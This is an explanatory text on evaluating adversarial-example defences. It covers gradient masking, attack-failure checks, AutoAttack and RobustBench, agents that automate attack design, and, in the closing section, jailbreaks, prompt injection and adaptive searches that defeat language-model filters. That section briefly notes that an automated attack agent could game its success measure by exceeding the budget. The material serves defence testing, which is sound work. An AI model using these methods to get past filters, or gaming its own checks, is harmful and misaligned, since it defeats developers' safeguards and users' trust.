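An attacker can also try adversarial examples made on a substitute model, as in the limited-knowledge test. Bose, Gidel and colleagues define a version of this attack that sends no queries to the target in *Adversarial Example Games*. The attacker knows what family of models the target belongs to, has data similar to its training data, and can train a representative classifier from that family. They train a generator of adversarial examples against a classifier that keeps learning to resist them, so that the examples don't depend on the quirks of one fixed model.

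Transfer can also expose a weak test of a defence. Before BPDA, thermometer encoding with adversarial training had kept 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack. Adversarial images made on an ordinary adversarially trained network, without the encoding, lowered its accuracy to 67%. The attack that used less knowledge of the defence was more effective, which is one sign of gradient masking.

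Substitutes and queries work well together because the substitute's gradient suggests a promising direction and a few queries show whether it works on the target. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They allowed 10,000 label-only queries per image and counted an attack as successful if the typical change to a pixel value was no more than about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Their attack succeeded on 30.7% of images without a substitute, 65.8% or 69.1% with one, depending on which, and 78.8% with both substitutes. A threat model in which the attacker lacks the weights should therefore specify whether the attacker can obtain or train similar models.

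### Defences that distort the scores

Attacks that use scores need far fewer queries than label-only attacks, so several defences leave the label alone and falsify the scores. A defence from 2022 called Adversarial Attack on Attackers, or AAA, changes the lead that the top class appears to have over the runner-up. In its first version, the reported lead moves the wrong way within each interval. With intervals of length 2, the rule for true leads between 2 and 4 is

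reported lead = 6 − true lead

If a change cuts the true lead from 3.5 to 3.0, the reported lead rises from 2.5 to 3.0, so an ordinary search rejects the change. An attacker who knows the rule instead keeps changes that raise the reported lead.

AAA's developers responded with a wavy curve, on which the reported lead sometimes moves the right way and sometimes the wrong way. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) got past this by reversing the search direction whenever progress stopped, and accuracy under attack on ImageNet fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. Dashtbani and colleagues use much the same tactic and call it the Pendulum attack.

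Both groups also proposed defences of their own. Fu and colleagues replace the wavy curve with one full of jumps, so that the attacker can't tell which way to read a change in score. Dashtbani and colleagues multiply all the logits by a random positive number, which changes the probabilities but not their order. Both groups accept that these defences do nothing against label-only attacks. The defences leave the labels and the decision boundary unchanged, so an attacker who looks only at labels gets the same answers as from an undefended classifier.

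Javeri and colleagues proposed the Gradient Confusion Defense, or GCD, which chooses false probabilities using the classifier's own gradients. Let f be the true lead of the top class and f̃ the reported lead. GCD looks for probabilities that minimise

(gradient of f) · (gradient of f̃)

while keeping the label the same and the total change to the probabilities within a limit. The product is smallest when the two gradients point in opposite directions, so an attacker who follows the reported scores should go astray. GCD approximates the solution and adds about 15% to the time needed to classify an input. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of the Square attack from 99.4% to 30.7% with an L-infinity budget, and from 87.8% to 4.2% with an L2 budget.

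For the adaptive tests, Javeri and colleagues combined the Square attack with EOT and with Pendulum. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and one classifier, a Vision Transformer. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Defence | Square with EOT | Square with Pendulum | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Random logit scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| GCD | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

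GCD did best of the three against these two attacks on this classifier. But the ordinary Square attack, with an L-infinity budget, had already succeeded on 33.8% of images against GCD on the same classifier. If the adaptive tests used the same budget, both succeeded less often than the attack they were meant to improve, and 30.1% is not the worst result that Javeri and colleagues measured.

Neither attack was designed for GCD. EOT averages out randomness, but GCD is deterministic, so repeating a query ten times gives the same answer each time. Pendulum was designed for AAA's waves, whereas GCD pushes the search off course more steadily. Javeri and colleagues themselves point out that averaging can't remove a consistent bias. So these tests of GCD are closer to a fixed attack set than to an adaptive attack.

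The measured angles also suggest that the attacker still receives useful information. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle between the true and reported directions stayed at about 25 to 28 degrees. The chance of misjudging whether a small step in a random direction helps is the angle divided by 180 degrees, or about 15%. On ten ImageNet images, many of the angles were nearer 50 degrees, which gives about 28%. These figures are rough because real attacks take larger steps, but an attacker who judges most steps correctly might succeed more often if allowed more than 1,000 queries.

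GCD doesn't change the predicted label, so, like the other score-distorting defences, it has no effect on label-only attacks. It doesn't prevent transfer attacks either, because an image that fools the original classifier also fools the defended one. An adaptive test should include both kinds of attack if the threat model allows them.

Returning only the label protects a service at least as well as distorting the scores, since an attacker can ignore distorted scores and use the label. Distortion is therefore worth considering only when users need the scores, and those users receive the distorted scores too. On ImageNet, GCD changed the probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, out of a possible 2, although Javeri and colleagues had set a limit of 0.5.

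## Checking whether a failed attack shows anything

The Gradient Confusion Defense stopped the Square attack on most CIFAR-10 images, although all the adversarial examples still existed. Any failed attack could likewise have missed adversarial examples that exist. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, whereas an attacker needs only one that does.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a robustness claim to a theorem and the tests behind it to a proof. A reader can reject a proof because of an error in one line without disproving the theorem. Similarly, a reviewer who finds a fault in a failed attack can reject it as evidence of robustness, even if nobody has broken the defence yet.

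### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking, and the reasoning is much the same for all of them. An attacker that can do everything another can should succeed at least as often. If it doesn't, something is wrong with its search.

If a single-step attack beats an iterative one, the iterative search has probably got stuck. An attack with 100 steps could take one large step and stop, so it should never do worse. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the attack objective after each step for a single input. If the objective isn't mostly improving, a smaller step may help.

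An attacker who has the weights can ignore them and send queries instead, so white-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones. When queries or transferred examples work better than gradients, the gradients are probably misleading, as they were for thermometer encoding. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports another case involving a defence that compresses images before classifying them. The defence did well against attacks that used its own gradients, but its robust accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because a white-box attack can have a higher average success rate and still fail on images where a black-box attack succeeds.

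**Unlimited change does not reach 100% success.** With no limit, an attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a real picture of a dog, so an attack that fails has missed adversarial examples that exist. Even an L-infinity budget of 0.5, on a scale of 0 to 1, is enough to turn any picture solid grey, which leaves any classifier guessing. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) describes a detector that had kept more than 83% accuracy against 15 gradient attacks with no limit on the change. Such attacks often treat yes-or-no features as continuous and then round them, which weakens the search. A new attack designed for such features succeeded 94.56% of the time. When changes must preserve the input's meaning, a success rate below 100% does not necessarily show that the attack is weak, because some malicious programs may have no working version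 that gets past the detector.

Random sampling can show that a gradient attack isn't working properly. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points around an input. Adversarial examples usually make up a tiny part of the permitted region, so random guessing is a very inefficient way to find them. If it finds one when the gradient attack has found none, the gradient attack needs fixing.

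**A larger budget does not raise success.** Every change allowed under a budget of 4 is also allowed under a budget of 8, so the success rate should never fall as the budget grows. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found cases where it did fall, in a network that reads marks on ballots. In two other networks in the study, confidence was so high that the computer's limited numerical precision rounded the gradients to zero.

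A defence can show none of these signs and still depend on masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines a defence that adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network. Its developers had reported that it passed all five checks. On 100 classes from ImageNet, with a budget of 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, the noise appeared to raise robust accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below the 50.9% without noise. The noisy network also had lower robust accuracy than the plain one in all 15 of their other comparisons using PGD with averaging.

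### Six indicators of a failed search

The warning signs come from comparing the results of different attacks. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) instead examines each attack's search for a misclassified input, and pairs each fault in the search with a remedy.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or the software can't compute it | BPDA |
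| Unstable predictions | The objective differs by an average of 10% or more at random points very close to the input | EOT |
| Silent success | The search found an adversarial example but returned a later input that fails | Return the best input found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The objective was still improving at the end | More steps or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the substitute model but not the real defence | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
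| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different objective |

The tester checks the first two indicators on about ten inputs before running the full attack, because either fault would make that run useless. Once the attack has finished, the tester checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If the attack is still failing and no other indicator has triggered, the tester tries it without a limit.

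Silent success is an ordinary programming error, and Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries. For incomplete optimisation, they track the best objective so far and calculate

late progress = (best value 10 steps before the end − final best value) / (first value − final best value)

The indicator triggers when late progress reaches 1%. If the best value starts at 5.0, reaches 1.2 after 90 steps and ends at 1.0 after 100, the last 10 steps account for 0.2 of the total drop of 4.0, or 5%, so the search needs more steps. This indicator would miss an attack that never moves, because such an attack makes no late progress either. That happened with defensive distillation, where the check for zero gradients caught the fault.

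Pintor and colleagues re-examined seven published defences, using 100 images for each.

| Defence | Main faults in the original attack | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Zero gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | Unstable predictions, silent success | 67% | 9% |
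| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps | 48% | 0% |
| Detector that tests images with noise | Unfinished search, tiny gradients | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection, which adds a class for suspicious images | Unfinished search, stuck in the extra class | 75% | 3% |

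None of the indicators triggered when PGD was run against an undefended network (0% robust accuracy) or an adversarially trained one (48%). Pintor and colleagues picked most of the seven defences because other researchers had already shown that the original tests were wrong. The results therefore show that the indicators can detect known faults, but not how common those faults are. The result on deep neural rejection is stronger evidence, since nobody had broken that defence before.

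They also attacked six more recent image classifiers. Even with no limit on how much they could change an image, the attacks failed on at least two of the ten images tried for each classifier. They called all six evaluations unreliable but didn't run a repaired attack on these classifiers, so none of the accuracy figures changed. An attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well when only small changes are allowed.

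### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues test an attack on a problem known to have a solution. They alter the defended classifier so that each image has at least one adversarial example within the budget, and then run the original attack. If the attack can't find an example that is known to exist, its failure on the real defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

For each image, the procedure is:

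1. Keep the whole network except its last layer.
2. Draw many random points well inside the budget around the image, and one or more exactly at its edge.
3. Train a new last layer to put the inner points in one class and the edge points in the other. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack from the unaltered image and record whether it reaches the other class.
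5. Try about as many random points as the attack made queries, as a control.

For example, suppose the filter that rounds its input to the nearest 0.1 receives 0.62, the budget is 0.2 and the planted example is 0.42. Inner points between 0.52 and 0.72 round to 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, and the planted example rounds to 0.4, so a new last layer can separate them with a threshold of 0.45. PGD never leaves 0.62, so it fails the test, while BPDA reaches 0.42 and passes.

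Random sampling would also do well here. Any value from 0.42 to 0.45 works. That is 7.5% of the permitted range, so 20 random points have a 79% chance of including a success. Passing this test would therefore show very little about an attack. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack finds nearly every planted example. The attack passes only if it also does much better than random sampling.

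Detectors need two versions of the test. In one, the planted example gets past the detector. In the other, the detector catches the planted example, and the attack has to find an input that is also caught. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, with a pass mark of 95%. For eleven of the defences, the original attacks failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, and the test led to breaks of the other two. For one of these two, the original attack had found only 4% of the planted examples because part of the network kept adjusting itself during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 brought the test score to 100% and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60% to 1% or less. For the other, the original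 attack had ignored a detector. A new attack that targeted both parts of the defence lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The two original attacks that passed the test were also flawed. One started from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test can't detect this flaw, because the altered classifier always labels the starting image correctly. The test of the other attack was too easy, since random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time.

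Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, although they had greatly reduced the defences' accuracy. A low score therefore suggests that a better attack may exist, but it doesn't invalidate an attack that succeeded.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used the test on a newer defence that combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. The original attack found only 60% of the planted examples. The defence's gradients had seemed useful because, as its developers pointed out, attacks on it produced changes that looked like the target class. A stronger attack cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

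The first version of the paper had a bug in its attack. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured its budget from the previous stage's output, so the total change could be ten times the limit. One of the defence's developers found the bug. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original images and the original defence.

### An ordered checklist

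The list below starts with the checks that could make later work pointless. It combines the indicators and the planted-example test with the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues.

1. Write down the threat model, and measure accuracy and false alarms on unaltered inputs.
2. Check on ten inputs that the gradient exists, isn't zero and doesn't jump about. Repair it if necessary.
3. Remove the defence, or fix its random choices, and confirm that the attack now succeeds.
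4. Run the attack on the complete defence from several random starting points, and keep the best input from each run.
5. Double the number of steps and try other step sizes until the success rate stops rising.
6. Remove the limit on the change and confirm that success reaches 100%.
7. Plot success against the budget and look for any fall.
8. Compare the results, input by input, with a one-step attack, random noise, a label-only attack and examples from a similar model.
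9. Plant adversarial examples and check that the attack finds them.
10. Use a separate program to confirm that every success obeys the budget and fools the real defence.
11. Publish the code, the trained model and all the attack settings.

A reviewer with only the paper can usually check the threat model, the settings and the comparisons between attacks, but needs the code and the model to plant examples. Some of the work can be automated. In *Auto-ART* (2026), 92% of the set-ups that the screening step flagged had gradient masking, but this figure does not measure how many masked defences the step missed.

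Carlini and colleagues warn against following any such list mechanically. They expect some useless defences to pass every item on their own list, and note that some of the strongest known defences, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, don't meet every item.

### Two warning signs in an invented table

Suppose a paper claims 66% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. It starts with 1,000 images that the classifier labels correctly and reports these attack success rates:

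| Attack | Budget of 4 | Budget of 8 | Budget of 16 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 12% | 21% | 30% | Not run |
| PGD, 100 steps | 18% | 34% | 47% | 71% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 18% | 34% | 47% | 71% |
| 10,000 random points | 2% | 4% | 7% | Not run |
| Label-only attack | 15% | 41% | 58% | 100% |

Two results suggest that PGD is missing adversarial examples. Its success rate stops at 71% even with no limit on the budget, and the label-only attack beats it at budgets of 8 and 16. PGD does pass other checks, since it beats the one-step attack and random sampling, and its success rises with the budget. Doubling the steps to 200 makes no difference, but this isn't reassuring, because a search that is stuck will stay stuck however long it runs.

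The table already refutes the claim, since the label-only attack leaves at most 59% robust accuracy at a budget of 8. The paper's figure came from PGD alone. If the image-by-image results show that the label-only attack succeeded on 120 images where PGD failed, then the two attacks together succeeded on 460 images, and robust accuracy is at most 54%.

The reviewer should ask the developers to check the gradients on some of those 120 images. If the gradients are zero, the developers should use BPDA, and if they are unstable, EOT. If the gradients look normal, the problem is probably the attack's objective. The developers should then repeat the attack with no limit and run the planted-example test before reporting a new figure.

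## Comparing adaptive attacks with fixed test sets and automated suites

Diagnosing a faulty attack takes an expert's time, and two experts may fix it in different ways. Many developers therefore run a standard test, alongside an adaptive attack or instead of one.

### Stored inputs, standard algorithms and designed attacks

A fixed test set takes the least computing because it reuses inputs made earlier, usually against another classifier. An automated suite takes more because it makes new inputs from each defence's own gradients or scores, but its method and settings stay the same. In an adaptive attack, the tester studies the defence and changes the method to suit it.

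| Test | What the tester renews for each defence | What many successes show | What few successes show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored inputs | Nothing | The defence fails on these inputs | Very little |
| Standard algorithm | The inputs | The defence is weak | The defence either resists the algorithm or disrupts it |
| Adaptive attack | The inputs and the method | The defence is weak | Some evidence of robustness, if the search was sound |

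Stored inputs and standard algorithms both count as fixed attack sets, since nobody chose them with the defence in mind, but they can give very different results. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, made adversarial images against the last layer of a network, then gave the same images to small classifiers that read its earlier layers. Most of these classifiers still gave the right answer, so a tester with only the stored images would have called the earlier layers robust. But when they aimed the same attack at one of the earlier layers, accuracy at that layer fell to zero.

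Stored inputs sometimes refute a claim, and are a quick way to check that an update hasn't brought back an old fault. Fixed sets of prompts serve the same purpose for language-model filters.

Standard attack algorithms take little effort to run, and their results can be compared and repeated. If one team reports 50% robust accuracy under an attack it designed itself, and another reports 40% under a different attack, the second defence may still be better, because its developers may have designed a stronger attack. When both teams run the same code with the same settings, their skill at designing attacks no longer affects the results, and anyone with the models can check the figures.

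*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) applies the same idea to attacks. Its benchmark, AttackBench, runs each attack on the same collection of models and counts every use of the model, so that no attack gets more computation than another. It scores each attack by how far its results fall short of the best results achieved by any attack.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack, the best-known standard test for image classifiers, combines four attacks with fixed settings (Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*).

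| Component | Information used | Aim | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Gradients | Any wrong label within the budget | 100 steps |
| APGD with a ratio of logits | Gradients | One of nine wrong labels within the budget | 100 steps for each label |
| FAB | Gradients | The smallest change that produces one of nine wrong labels | 100 steps for each label |
| Square | Scores | Any wrong label within the budget | 5,000 queries |

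APGD, or Auto-PGD, is a version of projected gradient descent that chooses its own step size, starting at twice the perturbation budget. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and more often after that. It halves the step size and restarts from the best input so far if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check improved the objective, or if the best result has stopped improving. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six hand-tuned versions of PGD on 43 classifiers. With cross-entropy as the objective, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the classifiers.

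The ratio of logits deals with overconfident classifiers. In its basic form, the attack minimises

(logit of the correct class − highest logit among the others) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

If the three highest logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the classifier is right, the ratio is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes neither the classifier's answers nor the ratio, but it brings the correct class's probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, APGD left robust accuracy at 89% when it used cross-entropy and at 0% when it used the ratio.

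Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic classifiers from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points. For the other classifier, the developers' figure was 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's, but they had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 steps per image.

These corrections are large for a test that nobody had tuned to the individual defences. Croce and Hein still proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

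### Combining attacks input by input

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks in the suite fail on it. The table shows an invented test with ten inputs, all of which the classifier gets right before the attack.

| Attack | Inputs on which it succeeds | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 4 | 60% |
| B | 4 to 7 | 60% |
| C | 8 and 9 | 80% |
| All three, combined per input | 1 to 9 | 10% |

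The best single attack leaves 60% robust accuracy, but all three together leave 10%. C looks like the weakest attack, but without it the combined figure would be 30%, because only C succeeds on inputs 8 and 9.

A reviewer can't work out the share of inputs on which at least one attack succeeds from the separate success rates. Attacks that succeed on 40%, 40% and 20% of inputs could together succeed on as few as 40% or as many as 100%. The developers need to publish the result for every input, or at least the combined figure.

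With real attacks, the gain from combining them is usually much smaller, because strong attacks tend to succeed on the same images. Among the deterministic classifiers in Croce and Hein's main results, combining four attacks lowered robust accuracy by at most about 2.2 points more than the best single attack did. The more important benefit is protection in case any one attack fails. On the classifier where it did worst, APGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did. The largest gaps for Square and FAB were 70 and 59 points, while the gap for the ratio version of APGD was never more than 12 points.

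When results from several attacks are combined, every attack must use the same threat model, since one with a larger budget would unfairly lower the combined figure. If the defence is randomised, repeated attempts can also produce an error by luck, just as resending a message can get it past a randomised spam filter. Croce and Hein therefore chose, for each image, the attack that did best on average over five runs, instead of counting a single error as a successful attack.

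### What RobustBench admits

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, used AutoAttack to create a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation budget is 8 on the 0 to 255 scale for L-infinity distance, or 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1 for L2 distance. A classifier has to meet three conditions:

1. Its gradients are generally not zero.
2. It makes no random choices when it classifies an image.
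3. It doesn't run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image.

These conditions closely match the three causes of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues identified. A defence that breaks one of the conditions may still be robust, but Croce and colleagues know of no standard test that measures such defences reliably. The leaderboard therefore ranks only defences that AutoAttack should measure well. Entrants must also publish a paper and give the trained model to the organisers, who test it themselves. The organisers may temporarily list an entry without the model, but they mark it as unverified.

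AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even an eligible classifier. One entry had claimed 52.4% robust accuracy. The gradient attacks did poorly on it, Square did much better, and the combined figure was 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then tried a simple adaptive attack, running Square from 30 random starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.4%, less than half of AutoAttack's figure.

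After this case, the organisers added a warning to AutoAttack that appears if Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. They also invite outside researchers to attack the entries, and they list both the robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has measured.

The highest robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for L-infinity changes was 66.56% in 2021 and 73.71% in August 2024. Newer entries may have passed that figure, so a developer who claims to beat the leader should give the date of the comparison. AutoAttack is still widely used. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, March 2026) calls it the community standard and relies on it for all its robustness figures.

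### A defence that did well against AutoAttack

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence shows how much the results of a standard test and an adaptive one can differ. The classifier receives four copies of each picture at different resolutions, with random noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast. Additional classifiers make predictions from the network's inner layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines these predictions.

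CrossMax prevents one badly fooled layer from deciding the result. It first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest resulting value from all the values for that class. Finally, it takes a middle or high-ranking value for each class, such as the median or the third highest. In the following example, which has three layers and two classes, an attacker has fooled only layer 3.

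| | Cat logit | Dog logit | Cat after subtraction | Dog after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Layer 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Combined | 1.7 (average) | 4.0 (average) | 0 (median) | −1 (median) |

A plain average favours "dog", by 4.0 to about 1.7, while CrossMax favours "cat". But CrossMax also keeps useful information out of the gradient. In this example, slightly changing the logits of layer 1 or layer 3 doesn't affect the combined result, so an attacker following the gradient can't detect progress on those layers.

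Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that an ensemble of three such networks, without adversarial training, had robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures with 100 classes. Adding some adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%, ahead of the leaderboard's 73.71% and 42.67%. RobustBench's conditions would exclude the defence because it makes random choices. The researchers used a version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers, which leaves out Square, so the warning based on Square could not appear. The main CIFAR-10 results came from only 128 images, so the 78% figure has a standard error of about 3.7 points, almost as large as the claimed lead of 4.4 points.

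Zhang and colleagues trained a single network with the developers' public code. They attacked 100 images from each dataset and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD against a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
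| The same, with more steps and draws and a logit-based objective | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| APGD adapted in a similar way | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Both adapted attacks, combined per image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single improvement on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a copy of the defence that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then submitting the resulting images to the real defence. APGD, which is part of AutoAttack, also worked well when Zhang and colleagues adapted it this way. AutoAttack's weak result was therefore due less to its search algorithm than to running that algorithm directly on CrossMax.

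On CIFAR-100, the network misclassified 36% of the images before any attack. Subtracting those errors makes the contrast between the attacks starker. AutoAttack added about 16 percentage points of error, and the best adapted version of PGD added about 50.

The first version of the adaptive test reported almost no remaining robustness, but it had a bug that let changes build up from one stage to the next. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, measured changes of about 8, 16, 24 and 31 after the first four rounds, when the limit was 8. The default setting of 20 rounds could have allowed a change of 160. Custom code has had fewer users than a standard suite, so there have been fewer chances for someone to notice a mistake.

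Fort also ran his own attack, within the correct budget, on a stronger version of the defence that used all 54 layers. He reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. The two tests used different models and attacks, so this result doesn't contradict the 13.6%. The original 72% claim was about the ensemble of three networks, which Zhang and colleagues could not test because its developers had not released it.

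Fort also raises an objection about the meaning constraint. He showed a lecture audience two altered images and a short list of classes, and most people agreed with the classifier's new answers, "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea. If the altered house looks like a road, it is unfair to count "road" as an error. But two images and a short list of options can't show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful changes resembled the new class.

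### Automating the design of attacks

Zhang and colleagues defeated most of the defence's claimed robustness using only existing techniques. They argue that breaking a defence now mainly requires applying known methods carefully, which was also true in the thirteen-defence study. If so, a computer program might be able to do the work.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* with agents, language models that can read files and write and run code. They began with 612,495 papers and narrowed them to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of that code still wouldn't run after a few hours' work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified implementations from a course that teaches people to attack such defences.

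The agent received the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It had to get the classifier running, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step and then extend this to a multi-step attack. An attack counted as successful if it cut accuracy to less than half its normal value.

| Language model in the agent | Success on real implementations | Success on simplified implementations |
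|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |

The paper gives the count behind the 13% as 6 of the 51 defences in one place and 9 in another. On either count, the agent did far worse on real code than on simplified exercises. The ranking of the two models also reversed, so someone who tested them only on the simplified exercises would have picked the wrong model for real work.

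Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. A single gradient step worked on 13, and the full attack succeeded on 11. None of the language models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that the old version didn't have. When the agent obtained a gradient that pointed the wrong way, it never worked out how to fix it.

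These rates depend on how success is defined. An attack on the CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues attacked would have to push accuracy below about 44% to succeed. AutoAttack's 61.8% and ordinary PGD's 54.0% would both count as failures, although both attacks do real damage. A truly robust defence might never fall below half, so even a perfect agent might not reach 100%. Some of the defences also had published attacks that the language models could have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues thought this made little difference, because giving the agent the relevant attack paper didn't help much.

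The results date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do in 2026. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. It did this mostly by recombining ideas from the existing algorithms.

A capable agent could combine some strengths of standard and adaptive tests, since developers could run the same agent on every defence and have it design a different attack for each. In the 2025 benchmark, the language model cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. The results would be less repeatable than AutoAttack's because two runs of an agent can produce different attacks. Researchers should therefore report the model, the computing budget and the number of attempts, and publish the final attack code.

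Automation also makes independent checking more important. An agent that keeps whatever raises the measured success rate could settle on an attack that exceeds the budget, as the first attack on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence did by accident. The agent should therefore not be able to change the program that checks the final images.

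## Testing filters for language models

AutoAttack gave developers of image classifiers a common minimum test, but language models have no equally dependable test. Developers of language-model defences usually test them with a stored collection of attack texts or a general search algorithm run on a small budget, and many have reported that almost no attacks get through. In adaptive tests of the same defences, far more attacks have succeeded.

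### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and filter models

In a jailbreak, the user of a language model words a request so that the model gives an answer its developer wanted it to withhold. An agent can read e-mails, web pages and files for its user and act through tools, programs that do things such as sending a message or paying a bill. In a prompt injection, the attacker, usually someone other than the user, plants instructions in something the agent will read. If the agent follows them, it acts for the attacker with the user's permissions.

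A filter model is a separate classifier that reads the text going into or coming out of a language model and blocks whatever it flags. The attacker has to get past the filter and still make the language model misbehave, which is the same task as fooling an image classifier and its detector together.

The meaning constraint is easier to check for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. In a test environment, a program can check whether the agent sent the forbidden message. Deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, so researchers often leave it to an automated grader, which is itself a classifier and can make mistakes.

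### Why gradients help less with text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. The gradient shows how to change those numbers, but the attacker can only swap one token for another. Suppose each token has a single number e, and the attacker wants to minimise (e + 1)². The current token is at 0, where the objective is 1 and the gradient shows that lowering e slightly would reduce it. An attacker could change a pixel to the best value, −1, but no token has that number. The only token below 0 is at −3, where the objective is 4, so following the gradient makes the attack worse.

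The Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) algorithm uses the gradient to suggest replacement tokens, then runs the model on the candidates and keeps the best. Its usual settings take 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a 20-token string. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend searching over the text directly.

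### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences. They considered attackers with three levels of access: full white-box access, queries that return the model's probabilities, and queries that return only its output. They assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence worked rather than how much computing power it took to break.

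All their attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores the results, keeps the most promising and uses them to make the next proposals. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- **Gradient search** used GCG, on one defence only.
- **Reinforcement learning** trained a language model to write attacks. It had five tries per session and 32 sessions per case, and the training favoured whatever had scored well. The attacking model was also given the part of each defence's paper that explained the method.
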